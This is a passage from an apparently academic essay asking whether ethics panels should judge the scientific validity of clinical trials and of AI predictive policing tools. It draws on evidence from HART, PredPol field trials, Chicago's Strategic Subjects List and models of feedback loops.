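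Another objection is that competent adults may judge risks for themselves. Edwards, Kirchin and Huxtable (2004) argued that committees were often wrongly paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good, and that volunteers should decide whether a study's harms and benefits were acceptable. They thought a committee could still prohibit payments as a way to recruit people. Garrard and Dawson (2005), in *What is the role of the research ethics committee?*, called these claims "unjustified and implausible". They described the committee instead as an expert body that weighs moral considerations and reaches a consensus on whether a proposal is acceptable.

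A committee's expertise does not by itself explain why its judgment should override a volunteer's. But a committee can refuse a useless trial for reasons other than protecting volunteers from their own choices. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that such a trial can draw patients away from better ones. Dawson and Yentis note that a misleading result can harm future patients, who never consented to the trial.

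Even a committee that dealt only with consent would need to know about the science, because it would have to check that the information sheet is true. A sheet that says "this study will help us learn which treatment is better" is false if the study can't do that. Researchers could instead tell volunteers that the study is too weak to answer its question. Dawson and Yentis reject this solution because it would abandon the committee's responsibility to protect participants from harm. A defender of free choice won't accept that reason, since it assumes that committees should protect people from risks they knowingly accept. Few people would be likely to volunteer after reading such a sheet, though. Consent alone therefore requires a committee to find out whether a study can answer its question, but not to refuse one that can't.

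The examples that defenders of free choice prefer also depend on good science. Morris and colleagues defend challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers with a disease. They report that more than 15,000 people took part in these trials between 1980 and 2021 with no recorded deaths. But they also argue that the trials can speed up vaccine development and yield results that are hard to get in other ways. Few people would defend deliberately infecting volunteers in a trial that could not show whether the vaccine worked. *The Role of Research Ethics Committees* (2021) takes a middle position, in which a committee ensures that research is worthwhile and makes participants a fair offer, and adults can then accept or refuse it.

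### The minimum test and the quality test

A committee judging scientific merit might ask whether a study can answer its question at all, which is a minimum test, or whether it has the best design, which is a quality test. Both sides often write as if these were a single task. Dawson and Yentis combine the two when they write that a study is unethical if it "cannot achieve its stated aims", or if researchers could achieve those aims better in another way. Researchers could improve almost any study, so the second condition, taken literally, would make nearly all research unethical.

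In *A Framework for Assessing Scientific Merit in Ethical Review of Clinical Research*, Binik and Hey (2019) divide scientific merit into value and validity. They argue that committees should assess both, and offer a framework for doing so systematically, transparently and reliably. They acknowledge that assessing merit now causes confusion and animosity between committees and researchers. Combining their division with the two tests gives four questions.

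| | Minimum test | Quality test |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Is the question still open, and would anyone use the answer? | Is this the most useful question to study with these resources? |
| Validity | Can this design answer the question at all? | Is this the best design for answering it? |

The arguments about risk and consent support only the minimum test. If a study can produce useful knowledge, its participants are not taking risks for nothing, even if another design would produce more. In the information sheet, researchers promise participants a contribution to knowledge, not the best possible trial. Dawson and Yentis's point about money does favour the quality test, but it is mainly a reason for funders to apply that test. Funders compare proposals, while a committee usually has to decide about one study at a time.

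The objections also apply mainly to the quality test. Choosing between two reasonable designs takes more expertise than noticing that a trial has no comparison group, is more likely to repeat scientific reviewers' work, and gives committees more room to extend their power.

Part of the quality test does belong to ethics. If a different design would answer the question as well with less risk, the committee should ask for it, as the Common Rule's condition on unnecessary risk implies. Furedy's shocks are an example. The committee should also raise flaws that would make a result misleading, like the single dose of shampoo, though that may fail the minimum test as well. The device could beat one dose and still be worse than shampoo used as recommended.

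The minimum test can be hard to apply. The UK study with a statistical power of 45% had some chance of detecting its effect, so it could have answered its question. Emanuel and colleagues would still reject it, because they require enough power to test the objective definitively. A more workable approach is to raise the standard as the risk rises. A committee might accept 45% power for an anonymous survey but refuse it for a trial of a toxic drug. Members would need someone to tell them the power and what it means, but they could decide for themselves how much uncertainty is acceptable given the risk.

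Some committee members already apply something like the minimum test. *Barriers and Facilitating Factors for Conducting Systematic Evidence Assessments in Academic Clinical Trials* (2021) describes an interview with one who was satisfied if the question was understandable and the methods could answer it. The member accepted a weak evidence base as long as the study was safe for patients. This standard covers validity but largely ignores value, and it could allow the kind of repetition that Fergusson found in the aprotinin trials.

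Harter's board did check value. A surgical team wanted to test whether a pain drug used during operations reduced shoulder pain afterwards. The board's scientific reviewers found ample earlier research in which the drug made no significant difference. The board asked the researchers why it should let them study a question that others seemed to have answered. The lead researcher asked to explain in the protocol how the new trial differed, and the board postponed its vote.

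## Does the argument carry over to AI systems?

The main argument for judging a clinical trial's science is based on volunteers accepting risks so that others can learn something. When a police force scores people on their risk of violence, those people have not volunteered, and the force is trying more to prevent crime than to learn. If the argument does not hold despite these differences, the case for judging whether such systems work needs another basis.

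### A clinical trial and a police tool

| | Clinical trial | AI tool in police use | Effect on the case for judging validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Participants agree beforehand | Officers do not ask the people scored | Strengthens it |
| Opting out | Participants can leave at any time | The people scored usually cannot | Strengthens it |
| Earlier review | Often a funder, peer reviewers or a drug regulator | Often nobody outside the force | Strengthens it, unless a regulator has tested the tool |
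| Benefit | Knowledge | A service | Strengthens it, but weakens the case for giving the job to an ethics panel |
| People affected | Often hundreds | Often thousands | Strengthens it |
| Changes after approval | Need the committee's agreement | Usually up to the force | Strengthens it, but makes a single review worth less |

In the debate over trials, defenders of free choice argue that adults who can consent should decide which studies are worth the risk. Police do not ask people's permission before putting them on a list, so a review panel would not be overriding their choice.

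Consent also gives research ethics committees a reason to check that the information sheet is true. A police tool has no information sheet, but its developers and users make public claims about it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They argue that the public has put up with these systems because of claims that they are accurate, fair and efficient. If those claims are false, the people using the systems have not been truthful to the public. Putting up with a system is much weaker than signing a consent form, but false claims undermine both.

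Participants can also leave a trial whenever they like. Wang and colleagues argue that decision-makers need more scrutiny when the people affected have less choice. A job applicant rejected by one company's software can apply elsewhere, but a defendant cannot pick a different court to decide on pretrial detention. By the same reasoning, a panel has little reason to worry about a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. Wang and colleagues also examined eight systems widely used in areas such as hiring, lending and child protection, and judged that none gave people a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

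The objection to duplicate review is weaker for police tools, because they often have had no earlier review. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) say in *RUDI*, a guide to developing police algorithms, that forces lack national guidance and so take an exploratory approach.

Other parts of government have acted on untested results. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how a testing company, ETS, used voice recognition in 2015 to look for international students who had sent someone else to take their English exam. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid. The Home Office started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet obtained an expert opinion. Experts' later estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

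The complaint about duplicate review is stronger where a regulator has tested a tool. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration strongly emphasizes performance in its guidelines for medical AI software.

A drug trial succeeds if it answers its question, even when the answer is that the drug does not work. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the committee asks whether the design can provide it. A tool in daily use is supposed to prevent violence, and if it fails, the force may not find out unless somebody measures the results. So a panel has reason to ask for evidence that the tool works, not just a plan for finding out.

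But this difference also raises doubts about whether an ethics panel should be the body that judges whether a tool works. Doctors do not need a research ethics committee's approval to prescribe a licensed drug, because a regulator has already judged whether it works. A panel that checks a police tool's accuracy is partly doing the job of a regulator that policing lacks.

The number of people affected also matters. The 92 trials that fell short in Hutchinson's study of uninformative research averaged about 700 participants each. According to Raji and colleagues, MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of those accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Fair Trials, a campaign group, found through a freedom of information request that Durham Constabulary had profiled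 more than 12,000 people with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast whether people in custody would reoffend. These are direct effects of using the systems, unlike the long-range effects of research that US boards should not weigh. Scale also makes blocking a good tool more harmful, so it is a reason to judge validity carefully rather than to refuse.

Finally, researchers normally need a committee's agreement to change an approved study, whereas a police force can retrain a model, move its cutoff or use its scores for something new. A tool can also get worse while its software stays the same. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report that Durham's partners built HART from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012 and estimated its accuracy at 68.5%. On records from 2013, its accuracy was 62.8%. Among people who turned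 out to be high risk, the share that HART identified fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the first estimate was too high, rather than because Durham had changed. Either way, a panel that approved the tool on the first figures would have expected too much from it.

### Raji and colleagues on systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate AI policy usually assume that the systems work and go straight to questions about bias, privacy or misuse. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and colleagues, which found that few guidelines acknowledge that a system might not perform as advertised. They also point to audits of hiring software, which check that the software selects people from each protected group at least 80% as often as people from the group it selects most often. The auditors rarely check that the software picks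 good employees, so a tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass.

They think the first question is whether a product works. If it does, people can weigh its costs against its benefits. If it doesn't, there is little to weigh, and nothing justifies harm to the people affected. This resembles the argument about useless trials, but it does not depend on consent or the value of knowledge.

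"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021, taken from a database that journalists help compile, into four types of failure. One type is the impossible task. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from people's appearance, although there is no plausible link between the two.

Another type is the engineering failure. Idaho built a formula to set how much help people with developmental disabilities would get from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data, and built the formula on the rest.

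Other systems fail after deployment because people use them in ways the designers did not plan for. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly increased the chance of a false match.

The last type is a failure of communication. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should use a much stricter setting. But Amazon had promoted the looser settings in its marketing, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default.

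Raji and colleagues chose incidents in which a failure had caused harm, so their collection is good evidence of how AI systems fail but not of how often. It also reflects AI as it stood in 2022, when they could call worries about losing control of highly intelligent systems extremely premature. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and a review panel can no longer presume that an AI product does not work.

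However, a better model does not solve every problem on the list. Raji and colleagues call many predictive policing tools practically impossible because accurate data about when and where crimes happen does not exist, and no model can learn from crimes that nobody recorded. A better model also cannot stop officers from uploading bad photographs. A tool may also work in one place and not in another. Wang and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic released in 2017 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic claimed a score of between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but a 2021 study found a score of 0.63. A panel therefore has to ask whether a particular tool does a particular job in its setting, and it cannot infer the answer from the general progress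 of AI.

Raji and colleagues think that treating these cases as product failures makes existing law easier to use. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers can rely on implied warranties, promises the law adds to a sale, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they did not buy it. Claims of discrimination or unfair procedure also become easier, because a public body can hardly call a decision sound if it came from a tool that does not work. Organisations can also audit their own systems and write performance requirements into their contracts.

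These remedies would be less useful against a police force's risk scores. Much of the law on the list protects buyers from sellers, so it does little when a force builds its own tool. The people it scores could try suing over a defective product, but when Raji and colleagues wrote, no such suit over software had succeeded. Most of these remedies come only after the harm, whereas a panel can act before deployment.

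### The legal version of the argument

For public bodies in the UK, the law offers a foundation that does not depend on any likeness between AI tools and clinical trials. Scoring people from police records will often interfere with their right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Oswald (2022), in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, sets out the four questions that courts typically ask about whether an interference is necessary and proportionate:

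1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Oswald concludes that whether a tool works is fundamental to whether it is necessary. A tool with no predictive power has no rational connection to preventing crime. The West Midlands force's data lab had hoped to predict violence from reports of community tension, but it dropped the project because it could not find a satisfactory link. If the force had used such a model anyway, it would have had no good answer to the second question.

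Few tools are that bad, and a rational connection is easy to show. The invented violence tool finds twenty times as many future offenders as a random choice would, so it is clearly connected to its aim. Evidence about performance matters more for the other questions. If officers could find the same 400 people from their own knowledge, without scoring 100,000, the force would have a less intrusive method. The 1,600 people officers would visit by mistake also count in the balance between individuals and the community. So besides proof that the tool beats chance, a panel needs to know its precision and how it compares with current practice.

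How precise a police force needs a tool to be depends on what officers will do with the result. Oxford University researchers developed OxRec, which estimates the risk of violent reoffending, and reported that between 21% and 37% of its positive predictions came true. They wrote that it was too inaccurate for individuals to justify preventive detention. Oswald also doubts whether police should use it for other interventions.

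Courts do not simply accept a government's claim that a measure is useful. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court set aside an order that had cut an Iranian bank off from business in the UK. Ministers had defended the order as a way to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court* (2013) reports that the majority wrote that proportionality "depends on an exacting analysis of the factual case" for a measure. The judges split five to four, which suggests how far people can disagree even when they apply the same test.

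Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* summarises a later ruling that judges must decide for themselves whether an interference is proportionate, but must give special weight to the assessment of a decision-maker with special expertise. A police force that never tested its tool would have a poor claim to that weight on whether the tool works. A panel that insists on tests therefore helps both the force and the people the force scores, and it acts sooner than a court can. Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, describes ways in which judicial review is not yet well suited to scrutinising AI decisions.

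This argument applies to public authorities. A company that uses AI to choose employees does not normally have to meet the same test, so its ethics board would need other reasons to ask about validity, such as the need to check that the company's claims are true.

### Trying a tool to find out

Sometimes nobody can show that a tool works until someone has used it. For such cases, Oswald, Grace and colleagues proposed "experimental proportionality" in 2018, which would let a public body use an unproven algorithm for a limited time and under controls. As Oswald later summarised the conditions, the tool must have at least a basic connection to a legitimate aim, there must be a reasonable belief that the harm to human rights is not excessive, and a dedicated body must review the results periodically.

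HART was their main example. It sorted people in custody into high, moderate and low risk, and those at moderate risk could be eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. When Durham Constabulary first used HART, nobody knew whether it made better forecasts than custody officers. The force therefore required officers to record their own forecast each time. Officers chose moderate risk in 61.4% of cases, and they agreed with HART only 55.5% of the time. The team needed data on later arrests to tell which was right more often, and they expected to make that comparison in time. Two of the four authors had close ties to the project. Sheena Urwin worked for the force, and Geoffrey Barnes worked at Cambridge, where statisticians had developed HART.

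The team did not want to extend the idea to every decision, and argued that algorithms should not be used at all for some, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. They also proposed ALGO-CARE, a list of questions for police forces that includes whether the force can demonstrate that a tool improves on the current system and justify its rate of errors. Oswald and Grace (2021), in *The Covid-19 Contact Tracing App In England and 'Experimental Proportionality'*, applied the idea to the app that told people they had been near someone with the virus, and suggested a five-stage review. Their *Submission to the Independent Review of Administrative Law* recommended combining the approach with robust, continuing oversight.

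Experimental proportionality makes a deployment much more like a clinical trial, because the force admits that it does not know whether the tool works and justifies the use partly by what it will learn. The argument for requiring validity then applies almost unchanged, since people bear the risks for nothing if the evaluation cannot show whether the tool works. Before the tool goes live, a panel should therefore ask what the force will compare it with, how long the experiment will last and what result would make the force stop. The panel has a reason to be stricter than a research ethics committee, because the people in this experiment have not consented to it.

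It could also ask for a silent trial first, in which the force runs the tool on live cases but nobody acts on the scores. This would measure the tool's accuracy without sending officers to anyone's home, but it could not show whether the visits do any good.

The proposal depends on somebody carrying out the review, because without a working review a temporary experiment can easily become permanent. Oswald says it must be independent, transparent and influential, with protected time and funding. But in 2022 the West Midlands committee had not yet been able to assess a tool in live use, and it had no way to audit whether the force followed its recommendations. In *External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption*, Sanchez-Graells proposes giving the job to a new public authority, which could guard against excessive experimentation.

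### Tools that work but are still wrong to use

An accurate tool can still be wrong to use. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test can have a licence, unless a model predicts that they will have an accident. Accidents fall at first. But the model favours wealthy neighbourhoods, parents cannot plan for when their children will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who fail cannot find out why. Drivers who pass start to think of themselves as safe and take more risks, so the gains disappear. Many of the other harms would remain even if the gains lasted.

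The worry is that an ethics panel that spends a meeting on precision and recall will not ask whether the police should be scoring people at all. Asking for better figures can also imply that better figures would settle that question.

Oswald's account of the West Midlands committee is some evidence against this. It draws on the published minutes for 18 projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. Members questioned the data and the accuracy of models, but they also regularly asked what officers would do to people, who else would see the results and whether labels such as "offender" would stigmatise young people who were victims themselves. However, the committee had neither the remit nor the resources to challenge the approach behind many of the projects, which was to identify risky people and act before those people did anything. The worry was therefore partly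 right, but the cause was the committee's remit rather than its interest in accuracy. Oswald wrote as the committee's chair, and the minutes may not show everything that members failed to ask.

Wang and colleagues would go further than most panels. They hold that systems of this kind are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them. They give seven reasons. Most of these are about whether the systems work:

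- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The thing predicted may not be the thing of interest.
- The training data may not match the setting.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict at all.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The other two are that error rates differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can fully fix, and that a proper system of appeals would use up the savings the tool promised. In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues also emphasize failure, writing that these systems "fail on [their] own terms". A panel that took this criticism seriously would spend more time on validity, though it would need to define validity more broadly than accuracy.

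Accurate predictions lead to bad decisions more often than test results suggest. In one example that Wang and colleagues cite, a model learned that hospital patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission, because doctors often sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The prediction was correct about the past, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed less care would harm those patients. Coston and colleagues describe the same danger in child protection. If investigations lead to support that prevents harm, a model trained only on past outcomes may recommend against investigating the families who would benefit most. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including Wang, Coston and Narayanan, have since written a working paper on this gap between prediction and intervention.

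The presumption against all such systems is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues studied eight applications, which they chose partly because the stakes were high, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each. But they counted their own analysis and evidence from similar systems as partial evidence, and eight cases cannot establish that every new tool will share the flaws. Their definition also leaves out tools that forecast where crime will happen, because these do not make decisions about individuals.

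Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can also be inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials rarely test the simple rules they use instead. Oswald, Grace and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to a standard of accuracy that does not exist in reality. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse, so their argument also needs a fair comparison with current practice.

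Coston and colleagues offer a different reply to the worry about neglecting legitimacy. They treat validity, agreement with people's values, and reliability as separate minimum conditions, and argue that people find it hard to judge values such as fairness if a tool is not valid. They cite a study of police stops in New York by Kallus and Zhou, in which a model's error rates were equal across groups among the people police had stopped but still differed widely across groups among all the city's residents. A panel that checked only for fairness, using the police's own data, would have approved a tool that was unfair to the people it would be used on. Coston and colleagues also want reviewers to ask whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all, because reviewers who follow a checklist of steps to complete before launch take the launch for granted.

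A panel need not always settle validity first, because some uses would be wrong however accurate the tool was. Police in England and Wales usually need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they stop and search someone. In *Black* (1995), officers were searching a house for drugs when the occupant's brother arrived, and they detained him because he was visiting a known drug dealer. The court held that this was only a general suspicion. Oswald argues by analogy that a risk score, which is based on someone's resemblance to past offenders, cannot provide reasonable grounds either. If a force proposed to search the 2,000 people on its list because of their scores alone, a panel could object without looking at the figures. But the panel would need to know how many of them the tool had flagged by mistake if the force proposed to offer them help instead.

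## How can anyone tell whether predictive policing works?

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and directing police accordingly. Tools that forecast places usually divide a city into small squares and mark the ones where crime is most likely during the next shift. Other tools, like the invented violence tool, score people on their risk of committing a serious crime or being the victim of one. A wrong forecast about a place wastes patrol time and may lead to needless stops, while a wrong score can send officers to someone's home.

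For either kind of tool, the claim that it works can be put to three tests.

| | Tools that forecast places | Tools that score people |
|---|---|---|
| Do the predictions come true? | Count the marked squares where the crime occurs, and the crimes that fall in marked squares | Count the high scorers who go on to offend or become victims, and the offenders or victims who had high scores |
| Do they beat current practice? | Have an analyst mark the same number of squares | Have officers name the same number of people |
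| Does acting on them reduce crime without undue harm? | Compare crime, stops and arrests with and without the tool | Compare people on the list with similar people who are not on it |

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as the violence tool would if officers already knew the names on its list. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) gives several reasons why better forecasts may still not reduce crime. The forecast may be too vague about time or place, the police response may not prevent anything, or officers may ignore the tool. A large relative improvement can also be tiny in practice. A method that identifies six of a city's future killers instead of one is 500% better, but it may still miss more than 99% of the killers.

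### Do forecasts of places come true?

The best-known software for forecasting where crimes will happen came from PredPol, a US company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime, a police shift and a square about 500 feet on each side. The journalists counted a forecast as correct if a crime of that type occurred in the square during the shift.

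Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts were correct, or under half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so the journalists had something close to a silent trial. The journalists also excluded the 129 forecasts for squares that officers had happened to visit.

The half a percent measures precision, the share of forecasts that were correct, and no software could have scored much higher under these conditions. Geolitica issued about 80 forecasts a day, but Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period, or little more than one a day. Even if every one of those crimes had matched a forecast, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been correct, or slightly more because some forecasts overlapped. The low figure therefore partly reflects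 how many forecasts the town received, though officers who followed them would still have found nothing almost every time.

Recall was better, with the software correctly forecasting 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. Judging that figure requires knowing how many crimes someone else could have forecast with the same number of squares, and the journalists had no other forecasts to compare. They thought the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) also quotes a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many of her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

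### The algorithm against the analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, did compare the two. Their algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimates the current rate of crime in each square as

rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since that crime).

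The background rate is high where there has been a lot of crime over the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The algorithm then marks the 20 squares with the highest rates.

In Kent, England, a police analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 squares per shift in two districts, and officers patrolled neither set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw each day decided whether officers got an analyst's map or the algorithm's. The team measured the accuracy of each map on the days when officers had the other one.

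| Area | Crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares | Expected from random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm did better in all three places, by margins that would rarely occur by chance. These percentages measure recall, while Plainfield's half a percent measures precision, so the Los Angeles figure of 4.7% doesn't contradict it. Precision was low in Los Angeles too. Over 117 days the algorithm marked up to 4,680 squares in Southwest, and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every hundred squares.

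The analysts were not a very strong benchmark. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes, and between 8% and 19% of the squares they chose, depending on the area, had no crime during the experiment. In Southwest, the analyst moved most of the squares every day, while 62% of the algorithm's squares were the same after thirty days. The algorithm may have done better largely because it stayed with places where crime persists. If so, a map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, but the trial did not include one. However, Mohler and colleagues cite other research in which statistical models beat maps of long-term hotspots.

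The researchers were also testing their own product. Mohler and a co-author had founded PredPol, three others were on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the trials. That makes it more important for independent researchers to repeat the trials, though the random draw and the identical-looking maps limited how much anyone's hopes could influence the officers.

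### Does patrolling the marked squares reduce crime?

Much of the early evidence that the software reduced crime came from comparing periods before and after its introduction. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that used PredPol in 2013 and rose in zones without it. Atlanta then adopted the software citywide. But crime in a zone can fall for many other reasons, particularly if a force picks zones where crime has recently been unusually high.

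Mohler and colleagues used a stronger design in three Los Angeles divisions. On each of 510 days, they randomly gave officers either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, without telling them which. Commanders asked officers to spend their free time on patrol in the marked squares and let them decide what to do there. The team reported that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's map had no statistically significant effect.

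The 7.4% is the estimated drop in crime from an average amount of patrolling in the algorithm's squares, compared with no patrolling there. It doesn't mean that crime was 7.4% lower than with the analyst's map. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, presents the figure as a significant difference from analyst-led patrols, but the trial report does not test that difference. The report estimates 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol with the algorithm's map and 0.47 fewer with the analyst's. The margins of error are so wide that chance could easily explain the gap.

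The random draw decided only which map officers received, and they patrolled the marked squares for longer on days when they had more free time. Busy, high-crime days leave officers less time to patrol, so crime could look lower on days of heavy patrolling even if the patrols did nothing. Comparing days with the algorithm's map to days with the analyst's map avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 of the target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but these figures don't show one.

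Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran another randomised trial in 2012, which RAND, a US research organisation, assessed in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The force matched six districts into pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to use forecasts. Its statistical model estimated the chance of a property crime in each block over the next month, and maps showed blocks above 40% in orange and those above 60% in red. The other three districts also paid officers overtime to fight property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

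RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts and few crimes a month in each, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The districts also didn't follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours officers spent on the project fell by more than 60% over the trial. The forecasts may not have added much either, since the marked blocks changed little from month to month.

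Two of the districts, under one command, had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. Their officers patrolled in dedicated cars, talked to residents and followed up recent crimes. The reduction disappeared when the effort dropped. In the third district, under a different command, officers worked on the project between ordinary calls, and crime did not change significantly. All three districts had forecasts from the same model, so the difference may have come from how officers used the forecasts, or from chance. RAND recommended that future trials keep the police response the same in both groups and vary only the map.

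The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of an expert workshop in the United States, still listed randomised trials as a way that could help validate forecasts of where crime will happen. One of its speakers, Ratcliffe, argued that predictive policing needs both accurate predictions and well-run interventions.

### Chicago's list of people

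In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom they considered at high risk of gun violence. The model behind it was designed to predict homicide victims rather than killers, using data on who had been arrested together. People scored higher if a homicide victim had been arrested with them or with one of their co-arrestees. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list by hand.

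Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who also wrote the Shreveport evaluation, followed the people on the list for a year. Three of them (0.7%) became homicide victims, compared with 0.4% of the 17,754 other people who had at least one of the same kinds of link. The model had found a group at higher risk, but more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed, and the list missed 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims.

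To see whether being on the list made a difference, the team compared people on it with similar people who were not, since staff had left off some people with high scores. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this rests on only nine arrests. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the team found a similar fall when it tested a start date several months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list appeared.

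Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at police performance meetings, and in over two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Headquarters gave commanders almost no advice on how to use it, and most commanders just told officers to contact the people named. People on the list became about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact with an officer. The police told the researchers that officers looked for suspects on the list after shootings. That could explain the extra arrests, and it means officers were using a list of likely victims as a list of likely offenders.

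*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes a visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man on the list who had no violent criminal record. A police commander came to his home to warn him against committing any further crimes. Chicago's evaluation counted contacts like this one but did not measure any harm to the people visited.

The model's developers have since improved it. They reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is far better than the first version, but it measures only how often the predictions came true, and the pilot's main weakness was how the police used them.

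### How patrols can confirm a forecast

All these studies compare predictions with crimes in police records, and a record exists only if someone reports the crime or an officer finds it. This can make a forecast look right when it isn't:

1. Officers patrol some neighbourhoods more than others.
2. They find more crime there, partly because that is where they are looking.
3. The software uses their records and marks the same neighbourhoods.
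4. The force sends more patrols, which find more crime.
5. The new records match the forecast, so it appears accurate, and the software uses them for the next one.

Lum and Isaac showed how this could happen with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the arrest records, they found that it would have sent patrols to those areas and targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the algorithm's confidence that crime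 was concentrated there rose steadily.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not following these forecasts. A national survey may not describe one city well, and *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, notes the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. Independent researchers had few alternatives because companies had not released the raw data behind their forecasts, as The Markup (2021) pointed out.

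In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model a police force with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. A sensible force would divide its patrols in proportion to those chances, sending about 52% to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share going to B instead moves towards 100%.

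This happens because the chance of adding a red ball on any day is the share of patrols that go to A multiplied by the crime rate in A. An area that gets more visits therefore collects more balls, which bring it more visits. Even if the two areas have identical crime rates, patrols settle into a split that depends on the starting balls and luck, so no one can tell from the records that the rates are the same.

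Reports from residents weaken the effect, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is there. If reports carry half the weight and reflect the true crime rates, about 54% of patrols go to B under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52%. But their simulations of PredPol still went wrong when they included residents' reports.

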